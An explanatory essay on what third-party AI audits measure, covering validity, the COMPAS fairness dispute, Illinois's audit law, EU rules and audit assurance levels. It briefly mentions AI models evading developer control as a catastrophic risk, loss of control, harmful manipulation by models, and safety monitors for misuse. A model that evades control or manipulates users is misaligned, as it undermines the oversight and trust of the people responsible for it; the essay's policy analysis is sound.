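# What Third-Party AI Audits Can and Cannot Measure

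## What is a third-party AI audit, and what does it mean for one to measure something?

A third-party AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by a body independent of the developer and its customers. The auditors report whether a claim is true or whether the system or company meets a standard. Third-party audits are long established in finance and aviation, where outsiders inspect confidential records and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They are recent in AI, where people use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) sometimes for the same activity and sometimes for very different ones.

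*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four terms. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim or property is true, such as the amount of computing power a company reports using for training. Evaluation means any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model, a system or the organisation operating it. Assessment covers both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims so that others can trust what the organisation states or know that it meets the applicable standards. Testing a chatbot on a set of mathematics problems is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when a qualified party does it, under a defined process, to settle a claim that other people will rely on. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much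 confidence an audit supports.

### Who audits, and how widely they look

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, uses "third-party" in a strict sense. Internal teams carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and only people with no contractual relationship to the company carry out third-party audits. Brundage and colleagues use the term more loosely. They allow a third-party auditor to sign a contract and accept a fee, provided that the fee does not depend on the result and the auditor has no direct financial stake in the company.

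The difference between the two senses has already caused a dispute. The company pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study as a "third-party audit" even though it had funded the study and several of its employees had co-authored it. Many researchers objected in an open letter. The strict sense excludes such a study, but an auditor without a contract usually sees only what the public sees. Audits that need confidential information about the most advanced systems can therefore be third-party only in the loose sense, and their readers have to look at the terms of the contract.

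In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (a US nonprofit concerned with civil rights in digital life), Bogen (2025) classifies assessments by scope and independence. In an exploratory assessment, assessors look for any harms they can find. In a structured one, they work through a list of harms drawn up in advance. In a focused one, they investigate a single harm in depth, and in a specific one, they check a single metric or requirement. Independence is low when a company examines itself, medium when a reasonably disinterested party verifies particular characteristics or practices, and high when impartial outsiders decide what to investigate and how to describe what they find.

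New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, shows how the dimensions combine. In a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen rated the law's audits as high in specificity, because they measure one particular bias metric, and medium to high in independence. Their specificity makes them good for comparing organisations but poor at detecting new forms of discrimination. A company's own red-teaming before release is wide in scope and low in independence, and it gives testers access early enough to change the product. Bogen declined to rank the two, since which is better depends on the purpose.

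### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot is safe for teenagers and a regulator asks an auditor to check. The auditor has to choose a target, define a construct, devise a measurement procedure and set a criterion before reaching a verdict. The middle steps come from the social sciences. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI resembles measuring democracy or ideology, because both involve abstract qualities whose meaning people dispute. They distinguish a background concept (everything people might mean by a word), a systematized concept (one explicit definition), the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. The details below are invented, but an auditor would face similar choices.

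Read naturally, the claim is about whether teenagers come to harm. An auditor could test that directly by following users for months, but it is quicker to examine the chatbot's replies, the underlying model, or the company's written child-safety policy. Suppose the auditor examines replies from the product as configured for accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds. The auditor is then assessing a set of texts, and good replies are evidence about teenagers only to the extent that bad replies are what would hurt them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial unit of analysis as if it were enough to judge the whole. Testing the underlying model on its own through its programming interface (API) would be even more partial, because the product adds hidden instructions, memory and filters.

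The construct is the abstract quality the audit is meant to measure, here safety. As a background concept, safety covers at least sexual content, bad medical advice, privacy, help with self-harm and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The auditor narrows this to something observable by specifying that when a teenager discloses an intention to self-harm, a safe reply gives no information about methods, points to a human source of help and does not encourage secrecy. Wallach and colleagues call such observable features indicators. They want auditors to write the definition down before building any test, because people outside machine learning can argue with a definition far more easily than with scoring code. A teenager might well object to this definition because a reply that recites a helpline number and ends the conversation feels like being sent away. Even if the auditor revises the definition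 in response, the verdict will cover only self-harm and leave out privacy, emotional dependence and the other hazards.

For the procedure, suppose clinicians write 500 messages in a teenager's voice, send each in a fresh conversation, and have trained annotators mark every reply on the three indicators. A reply that fails on any indicator counts as unsafe. The result depends heavily on small decisions, such as who annotates, how annotators should mark borderline replies, and which population of conversations the 500 messages represent. Without an explicit definition, these decisions are hidden. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. The tests' designers went almost directly from a general description of a stereotype to a test, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas about, for example, whether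 a true generalisation can be a stereotype.

Suppose 6 of the 500 replies, or 1.2 percent, are unsafe. Whether the chatbot passes depends on the criterion. It passes if the criterion is "under 2 percent", but fails if the criterion is "no reply may describe a method" and one of the six does. Bogen advises evaluators to fix the acceptable range before they run the test. Brundage and colleagues suggest registering the questions, metrics and success criteria in advance, so that auditors cannot fit them to early results, but concede that there is not yet an accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for advanced AI systems.

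With the 2 percent threshold, the auditor can state that on a certain date one configuration of the product gave acceptable replies to at least 98 percent of 500 single messages about self-harm, using a three-part definition of "acceptable". The company will be tempted to announce that auditors have found its chatbot safe for teenagers. Financial auditors have long called this problem the "expectations gap", meaning the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditors agreed to check.

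### Construct validity and ecological validity

A procedure can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) therefore distinguish reliability from construct validity. A measurement is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, including at different times. As an example of unreliability, they cite Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and that the case for it rests on several kinds of evidence.

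A chatbot reply that contains no methods, gives a helpline number and agrees with the teenager that their family would be better off without them meets all three indicators, so the definition omits something important (a failure of content validity). A chatbot that answers every sad message with the same helpline notice would get a perfect score, which suggests that the score partly measures caution rather than safety (a problem of discriminant validity). Convergent validity is in doubt if clinicians who judge the replies by an established method rank the products in a different order, and predictive validity is in doubt if products with better scores draw just as many complaints from families. If developers respond to the published audit by adding the helpline notice everywhere, the audit has changed what it was meant to measure, which is a problem of consequential validity.

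The most common threat to validity is a proxy, an easy measurement used in place of a hard one. Jacobs and Wallach recount the work of Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on models that US health systems use to select patients for extra care. The models predicted patients' future costs instead of their future needs. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so a model could predict costs very well and still select the wrong patients. In one such model, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black.

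Ecological validity is the degree to which a test result predicts what happens in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to reproduce real conditions of deployment and to check that the system they test matches the one the public gets. The 500 messages look weak on this measure. Adults wrote them, each states its meaning outright, and each stands alone. A real teenager may hint or joke, may have talked to the chatbot every night for a month with its memory switched on, and may have given a false date of birth. A test of single replies also cannot measure harms that build up over a long exchange.

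An audit can be strong in one kind of validity and weak in the other. For example, searching a large sample of real teenagers' conversations for the word "helpline" would have excellent ecological validity but very little construct validity. Wallach and colleagues hold that auditors must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. If a self-harm test works on adults' messages, auditors would still need to check that it works on 14-year-olds' messages.

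### Why the criterion matters: the COMPAS dispute

Even when two parties share a target and a dataset, they can reach opposite verdicts. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, reporters at the investigative newsroom obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. They treated every score of 5 or above as a prediction of reoffending. Their published counts, for defendants with two years of follow-up, give these rates:

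| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

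ProPublica pointed to the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. The developer, Northpointe, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that these statistics ignore the groups' different base rates, and maintains that the scales are equally accurate for both groups. Northpointe relied on the last row of the table, which shows that defendants labeled higher risk reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups. This is a form of calibration, the requirement that a given score correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out, when a scale has only two categories, calibration means equal predictive values.

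Both sides were right about the figures they chose. The agreement in the last row is only approximate and relies on the weaker data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error distorts predictive values but has little effect on false positive rates.

Better data would not have ended the dispute, however, because the two criteria conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. The tool meets Northpointe's standard equally well in both groups, since 60 percent of the people it flags in each go on to reoffend. It also flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group.

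- In group A it catches 300 reoffenders. They are 60 percent of the flags, so there are 500 flags and 200 of them are false. Among the 500 people who will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40 percent.
- In group B it catches 120 reoffenders out of 200 flags, and 80 flags are false. Among the 800 people who will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 10 percent.

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of reoffenders caught and *v* the predictive value, the false positive rate is *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*. If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. If the designers instead give group B the error rates of group A, the tool flags 120 reoffenders and 320 others in group B. A flagged person then has a 60 percent chance of reoffending in group A but a 27 percent chance in group B. To equalise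 both *v* and the false positive rate, the designers would have to catch four times as large a share of the reoffenders in group B as in group A. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that giving both groups the same average score is also inconsistent with calibration when base rates differ.

Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the parties disagreed about what fairness is, and that the statistics hid a choice of values from the people most affected by it. Equal predictive values serve the judge, who can read a score the same way for everyone, while equal error rates serve the defendant who will not reoffend and wants no greater risk of a wrong label than anyone else. Neither criterion corrects for the fact that COMPAS counts new arrests rather than new crimes, so false arrests and undetected offences affect every percentage in the table.

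*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats the case as a warning for audits of deployed AI in general. It reports that a single auditing tool can support either side's claim, depending on which definition of fairness it is given. The same dispute could arise over a chatbot's self-harm alarm. If group A is teenagers with a history of depression, group B is all other teenagers, and the numbers are the same as above, the company can truthfully report that its alarms are equally trustworthy in both groups. A critic would also be right that, among teenagers who are in no danger, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to have their parents called.

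Auditors of COMPAS had a recorded outcome for each defendant, but auditors of chatbots must first decide what to examine. Most current audits examine one of four things: scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the properties of a system's outputs, the properties of the model that produces them, or a company's compliance with a written policy or law. A fifth possible target is the effect on users, which was the subject of the claim about teenagers before the auditor began to narrow it. Vadlamani and colleagues find no good benchmarks and no clear starting point for audits of how people understand, trust and respond to AI systems.

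## What do current audit laws and frameworks tell auditors to examine?

A statute, voluntary agreement or certification scheme usually determines what an auditor examines, the criterion to apply, the evidence the auditor may see and how much the public can read. Most current schemes direct auditors to examine a company's procedures, and some direct them to examine a model or a single statistic. A few mention effects on users, such as harm to mental health, but do not specify how to measure them.

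### Illinois: compliance with a published safety framework

In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety obligations on the largest AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it went significantly further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

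The Illinois audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". A company is one if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A model trained with less computing power doesn't count as a frontier model under this definition, even if it is equally capable. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, because capability bears more directly on risk.

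From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must have a third party audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to write, publish, implement and follow a "frontier AI framework", which documents its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state periodic summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the safeguards used in response, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and the use of third parties to assess risk.

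The company decides how to approach each matter, so the auditor assesses it partly against the statute and partly against a document the company wrote about itself. A company complies with a threshold by meeting the level it set, however lenient or strict. The mandatory audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, which is in Section 15 rather than Section 10.

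The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit much further. The Illinois General Assembly defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
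- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose replies from the chatbot whose maker claims it is safe for teenagers contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each in a different household. The total exceeds 50, but the deaths did not result from a single incident, and bad advice to a distressed user is not on the list of conduct. The developer could comply fully with Section 10 even if its auditor never read a conversation with a teenager. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act closely follows the definitions in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that all three laws concentrate on the most severe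 potential harms.

The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The audit provisions do not mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor who wanted to rerun a safety test would have to argue that the test was reasonably necessary, or rely on the Act's general reference to accepted auditing standards and best practices.

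The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The report must also cover the method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act entitles the state agency and the Attorney General, who enforce it, only to a redacted report, so they may see less than the company's board.

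Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. These are small sums for a company with revenues above $500 million, and a published finding of non-compliance may well cost it more.

### The White House accord: whether internal controls work

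On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and ensure that the models do not break into technical systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works as intended. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

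The external auditor here examines whether the controls are effective. This is a more demanding question than whether a company followed its own framework, because a company can faithfully follow a useless procedure. Illinois auditors must assess internal controls too, but as part of a compliance audit. It is less clear how well a control must work to count as effective. For example, auditors could disagree about whether a monitor that catches 95 percent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack is effective. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so at least part of the criterion was still undecided when they signed.

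Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the omission still matters. One of Desai's examples of a conflict is an evaluator who helped to design the controls under review. Illinois prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the result, but its audit provisions do not expressly bar a firm from auditing controls that it helped to design.

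The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The federal government has a separate framework under which it tests advanced models itself before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House planned to share the framework's details only with a select group of companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what criterion a model met when it went through this process.

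### European rules: risk assessments and model evaluations

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers an AI product only if the product is such a service or part of one. Article 37 requires companies that run services of this size to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the company has met its duties under Chapter III of the Act and any commitments it has made under certain codes of conduct.

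One of those duties, in Article 34, is to identify, analyse and assess the "systemic risks" that the service creates. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and the protection of minors, as well as illegal content. They also include serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being, so this audit comes closer than the other mandatory audits described here to examining effects on users. But the auditor examines the company's own assessment and whether the company carried it out diligently, and does not have to find out whether anyone's well-being has declined. If a platform surveys 5,000 users about their mood and concludes that the risk is low, the auditor can criticise the survey, but Article 37 does not require the auditor to conduct a better one. The Act also does not specify a scale, a comparison group or a level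 of harm that is too high.

The DSA gives auditors stronger rights than the Illinois Act spells out. The company must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. A firm cannot do the audit if it sold the company other services related to the matters under audit during the previous 12 months. This rule addresses Desai's example of the firm that audits its own work. The auditors' final opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the company has a month to respond to the recommendations. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it and may remove confidential passages, but regulators get the complete version.

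The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, focuses on the model. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators produce evidence about the model for the company's report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary of that report. Evaluators do not have to give an overall verdict on the company, so their work is closer to an evaluation than to an audit.

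The code requires companies to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the code mentions multi-turn conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence. This definition covers only some of the ways AI can affect how users understand the world, because the manipulation has to be strategic and has to target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It would not cover someone who gradually adopts a chatbot's mistaken account of their marriage, since nobody set out to mislead them.

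The code lets companies choose from a list of measurement methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. An uplift study could show that a model helps a propagandist write more persuasive messages, and a test with volunteers could show that the messages change opinions. Neither would show how often the public product changes the opinions of people who use it for something else.

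### New York City: one prescribed statistic

Unlike the broad European risk lists, New York City's Local Law 144 covers only bias. An employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the city's rules require the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules define the groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

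The auditor normally works from records of how employers have used the tool, and may use test data when there are too few records. The employer then publishes a summary with the ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio. US employment regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool, subject to other laws against discrimination.

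The fixed formula leaves the auditor little room to choose a flattering measure, but it also narrows what the audit examines. The prescribed ratios do not cover age or disability. They also do not show whether the tool selects people who are good at the job, because a tool that picked candidates at random would tend to score close to 1 for every group.

### Private certification: management systems and agents

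Companies can also buy a certificate to show their customers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation develops or uses AI. A certification body examines documents and records and interviews staff to check that the organisation follows its processes. The standard requires a process for assessing the consequences of AI systems for individuals, groups and societies. As with the DSA, the auditor checks that the organisation has and follows this process, so a certificate does not mean that a particular chatbot passed a test. Outsiders usually see the certificate and its scope, but not the auditor's full report.

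AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), puts more weight on the product. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the US professional body for accountants, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reviews a service company's controls over security and related matters. The combination adds technical testing of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Brundage and colleagues mention AIUC's work because insurers could use it to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Insurers mainly need to know how likely an agent is to cause a loss that leads to a claim. A user's growing reliance on a chatbot rarely leads to a claim, so insurers have less reason to pay to measure it.

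### A proposal to audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for audits of advanced AI, though it has no legal force. They want auditors to verify companies' claims and to judge systems and practices against the companies' own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. These audits would cover four categories of risk.

- *Intentional misuse* is the use of AI by malicious people, for example for cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud or sexual images of children.
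- *Unintended system behaviour* covers dangerous acts that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as the permanent deletion of critical files. It includes misalignment and loss of control.
- *Information security* concerns the theft or sabotage of models and the exposure of research or customer data.
- *Emergent social phenomena* arise from interaction between people and AI systems and do not fit neatly under misuse or unintended behaviour. The examples are addiction to AI, emotional dependence on it, psychosis that AI induces or enables, and facilitation of self-harm.

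The paper tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The four categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents, or did not cause very significant harm. This is reasonable evidence that the list covers the events people report, but weaker evidence that it covers slow changes in users, such as gradually losing touch with friends, because people are unlikely to report them.

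Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave "structural risks" out of their framework, though they do not oppose auditing them. These risks arise as AI reshapes the systems and environments around it. One of the paper's examples is the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI for analytical work. An audit that followed the framework would look into emotional dependence on a chatbot but could ignore a decline in users' ability to judge an argument for themselves.

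The unit of audit is the company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine the public chatbot and miss a riskier version built for a single customer. The company might relax a filter or add a tool after the audit, making the findings out of date. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm once it can use software tools to carry out a series of actions. If a company protects its public product well but leaves its model weights exposed, a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Auditors should therefore examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Records of how the company used its hardware can reveal a training run that it did not mention.

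Because parts of a company also change at different speeds, the paper recommends deep reviews of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of the product's behaviour. By this standard, the annual audit in Illinois suits a company's decision-making procedures better than its chatbot, because the chatbot's hidden instructions could change a week after the auditor signs off.

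### What each assurance level lets an auditor conclude

Each of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rules out some errors but not others. Suppose the company behind the teenagers' chatbot claims that it releases a new version only after that version passes a self-harm test. The claim is hypothetical, but the methods and limits below for each level come from Brundage and colleagues.

**AAL-1** provides limited assurance. A small team spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on one system. It tests several versions through the API, with safety filters on and off, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews key staff. The team could confirm that the company has a written rule about the self-harm test and that the versions it examined pass standard tests, but it would largely have to take the company's word that staff follow the rule. A typical AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week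 evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The paper counts the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits.

An **AAL-2** audit provides moderate assurance and takes several months or more. Auditors get grey-box access to one or more systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examine is the one the public uses. At this level, they could conclude that the company ran the self-harm test properly before this release. They can also catch careless work and selective reporting of good results, but only in the areas they sample. They could miss an undisclosed model or a well-planned fraud.

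At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, several accredited auditors work with the company for years, and someone other than the company pays them. They have white-box access to all models, may examine any system or decision, and review major decisions as they happen. They could report with high confidence that every version passed the test before release and that the company has not hidden any major training run. A company might still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment they rely on or by colluding with others.

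At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat. Independent teams make unannounced inspections, examine hardware for tampering and rely on logs that reveal any alteration. This level borrows from how arms control treaties are verified, and its proponents suggest it could one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Some risk remains from evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

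The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and says the most advanced companies should reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. The Illinois Act does not require any particular level. An auditor who only read the company's documents would rely on its statements about as heavily as AAL-1 allows. One who also examined decision records, interviewed staff across the company and repeated some tests would come closer to AAL-2.

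An AAL-4 audit of the invented claim would show almost beyond doubt that the company runs its self-harm test, but the test might still be a poor one, so even this audit would not establish that teenagers are safe. Higher levels extend an audit from one system to the whole company, but they do not supply a valid measure where none exists. For the four levels, the paper lists tests of models, monitoring of systems, inspection of records and facilities, and interviews with staff, but no studies of users. It includes patterns of user behaviour among the fast-changing things that auditors should monitor continuously, but does not specify which patterns would indicate dependence.

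### Where effects on users appear

Brundage and colleagues compare their four categories with existing rules and find that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover emergent social phenomena, such as addiction and emotional dependence. The EU code and the policies of the leading AI companies cover them in part. An auditor who works only from company policies and state law therefore has few criteria for assessing them, even when the audit's scope includes them.

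Rules outside the audit regimes come somewhat closer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats human-AI interaction as one of six categories of monitoring for AI systems after release. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025, requires measurement. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and they must use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. Operators choose the method and do the measuring themselves. An earlier version of the bill included regular third-party audits, but legislators removed them before it passed.

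The table compares the regimes by the object that each sets for the auditor or evaluator.

| Regime | Object | Criterion | Does it name effects on users? | Does it prescribe a way to measure them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Company's compliance with Section 10 | The statute and the company's own framework | No, only catastrophic risks | No |
| White House accord | Company's internal controls | Whether the controls work | No | No |
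| DSA, Article 37 | Platform's compliance, including its risk assessment | Duties in Chapter III and voluntary commitments | Yes, physical and mental well-being | No |
| EU code of practice | Model's capabilities and tendencies | Risk levels that the company defines | In part, through harmful manipulation | No, it lists general methods |
| Local Law 144 | Hiring tool's outcomes by group | None, since there is no pass mark | No, it covers job candidates | Not for users; it prescribes impact ratios for candidates |
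| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation's management system | Requirements of the standard | In general terms, as consequences for individuals | No |
| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Company as a whole | Company claims and policies, regulations, best practices | Yes, including addiction and emotional dependence | No |

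## What does a benchmark score show about the product people use?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. An auditor with only a few weeks will probably rely heavily on benchmarks. Claims about an ability, such as reasoning, or a product, such as ChatGPT, need evidence beyond the score, though readers tend to treat the score as a fact about both.

### How a benchmark produces a score

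*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In the widely used benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to solve grade-school math word problems. The metric is exact match, so an answer is correct only if it is the same number as in the answer key. A tester sends each problem to the model, extracts the final number from each reply and reports the percentage that match the key.

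Other benchmarks leave more decisions to the tester. Suppose a model declines 100 of 200 factual questions and answers 60 of the other 100 correctly. Its score is 30 percent if the tester counts the declined questions as wrong and 60 percent if the tester leaves them out. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) leave them out for one benchmark in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*.

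Auditors like benchmarks because they are cheap to run and their results are easy to check and compare. Once someone has written the questions, a program can send thousands of them through the API with little supervision. Another tester can check the result by running the same questions with the same settings. Since every model gets the same questions, an auditor can compare this year's model with last year's, or one company's model with another's, more directly than through staff interviews or document reviews.

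### From the score to the ability

The first inference depends on construct validity, and Bean and colleagues reviewed how well benchmark designers support it. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 experts examined the 445 benchmarks that met the inclusion criteria.

About 22 percent of the papers did not define what their benchmark was meant to measure. Of the definitions in the other papers, 47.8 percent were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, because people disagree about what terms like "harmlessness" mean. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5 percent used only constructed ones, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare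 models, so readers often cannot tell whether a one-point lead is due to chance. Just over half of the papers (53.4 percent) gave any evidence that the benchmark validly measured what it was meant to measure.

The choice of questions can also distort a score. In 12.3 percent of cases, the designers relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

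Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that anyone who uses it to make claims about logical reasoning in general needs to justify them further. Its designers wrote new problems, had people check them and acknowledged that solving them takes reading comprehension as well as logic. But models scored significantly lower when other researchers gave them new problems of the same kind. The likely cause is contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the original problems or close copies.

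The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A single reviewer judged most of the papers, and when a second reviewer assessed a random sample of 46, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16 percent for statistical testing.

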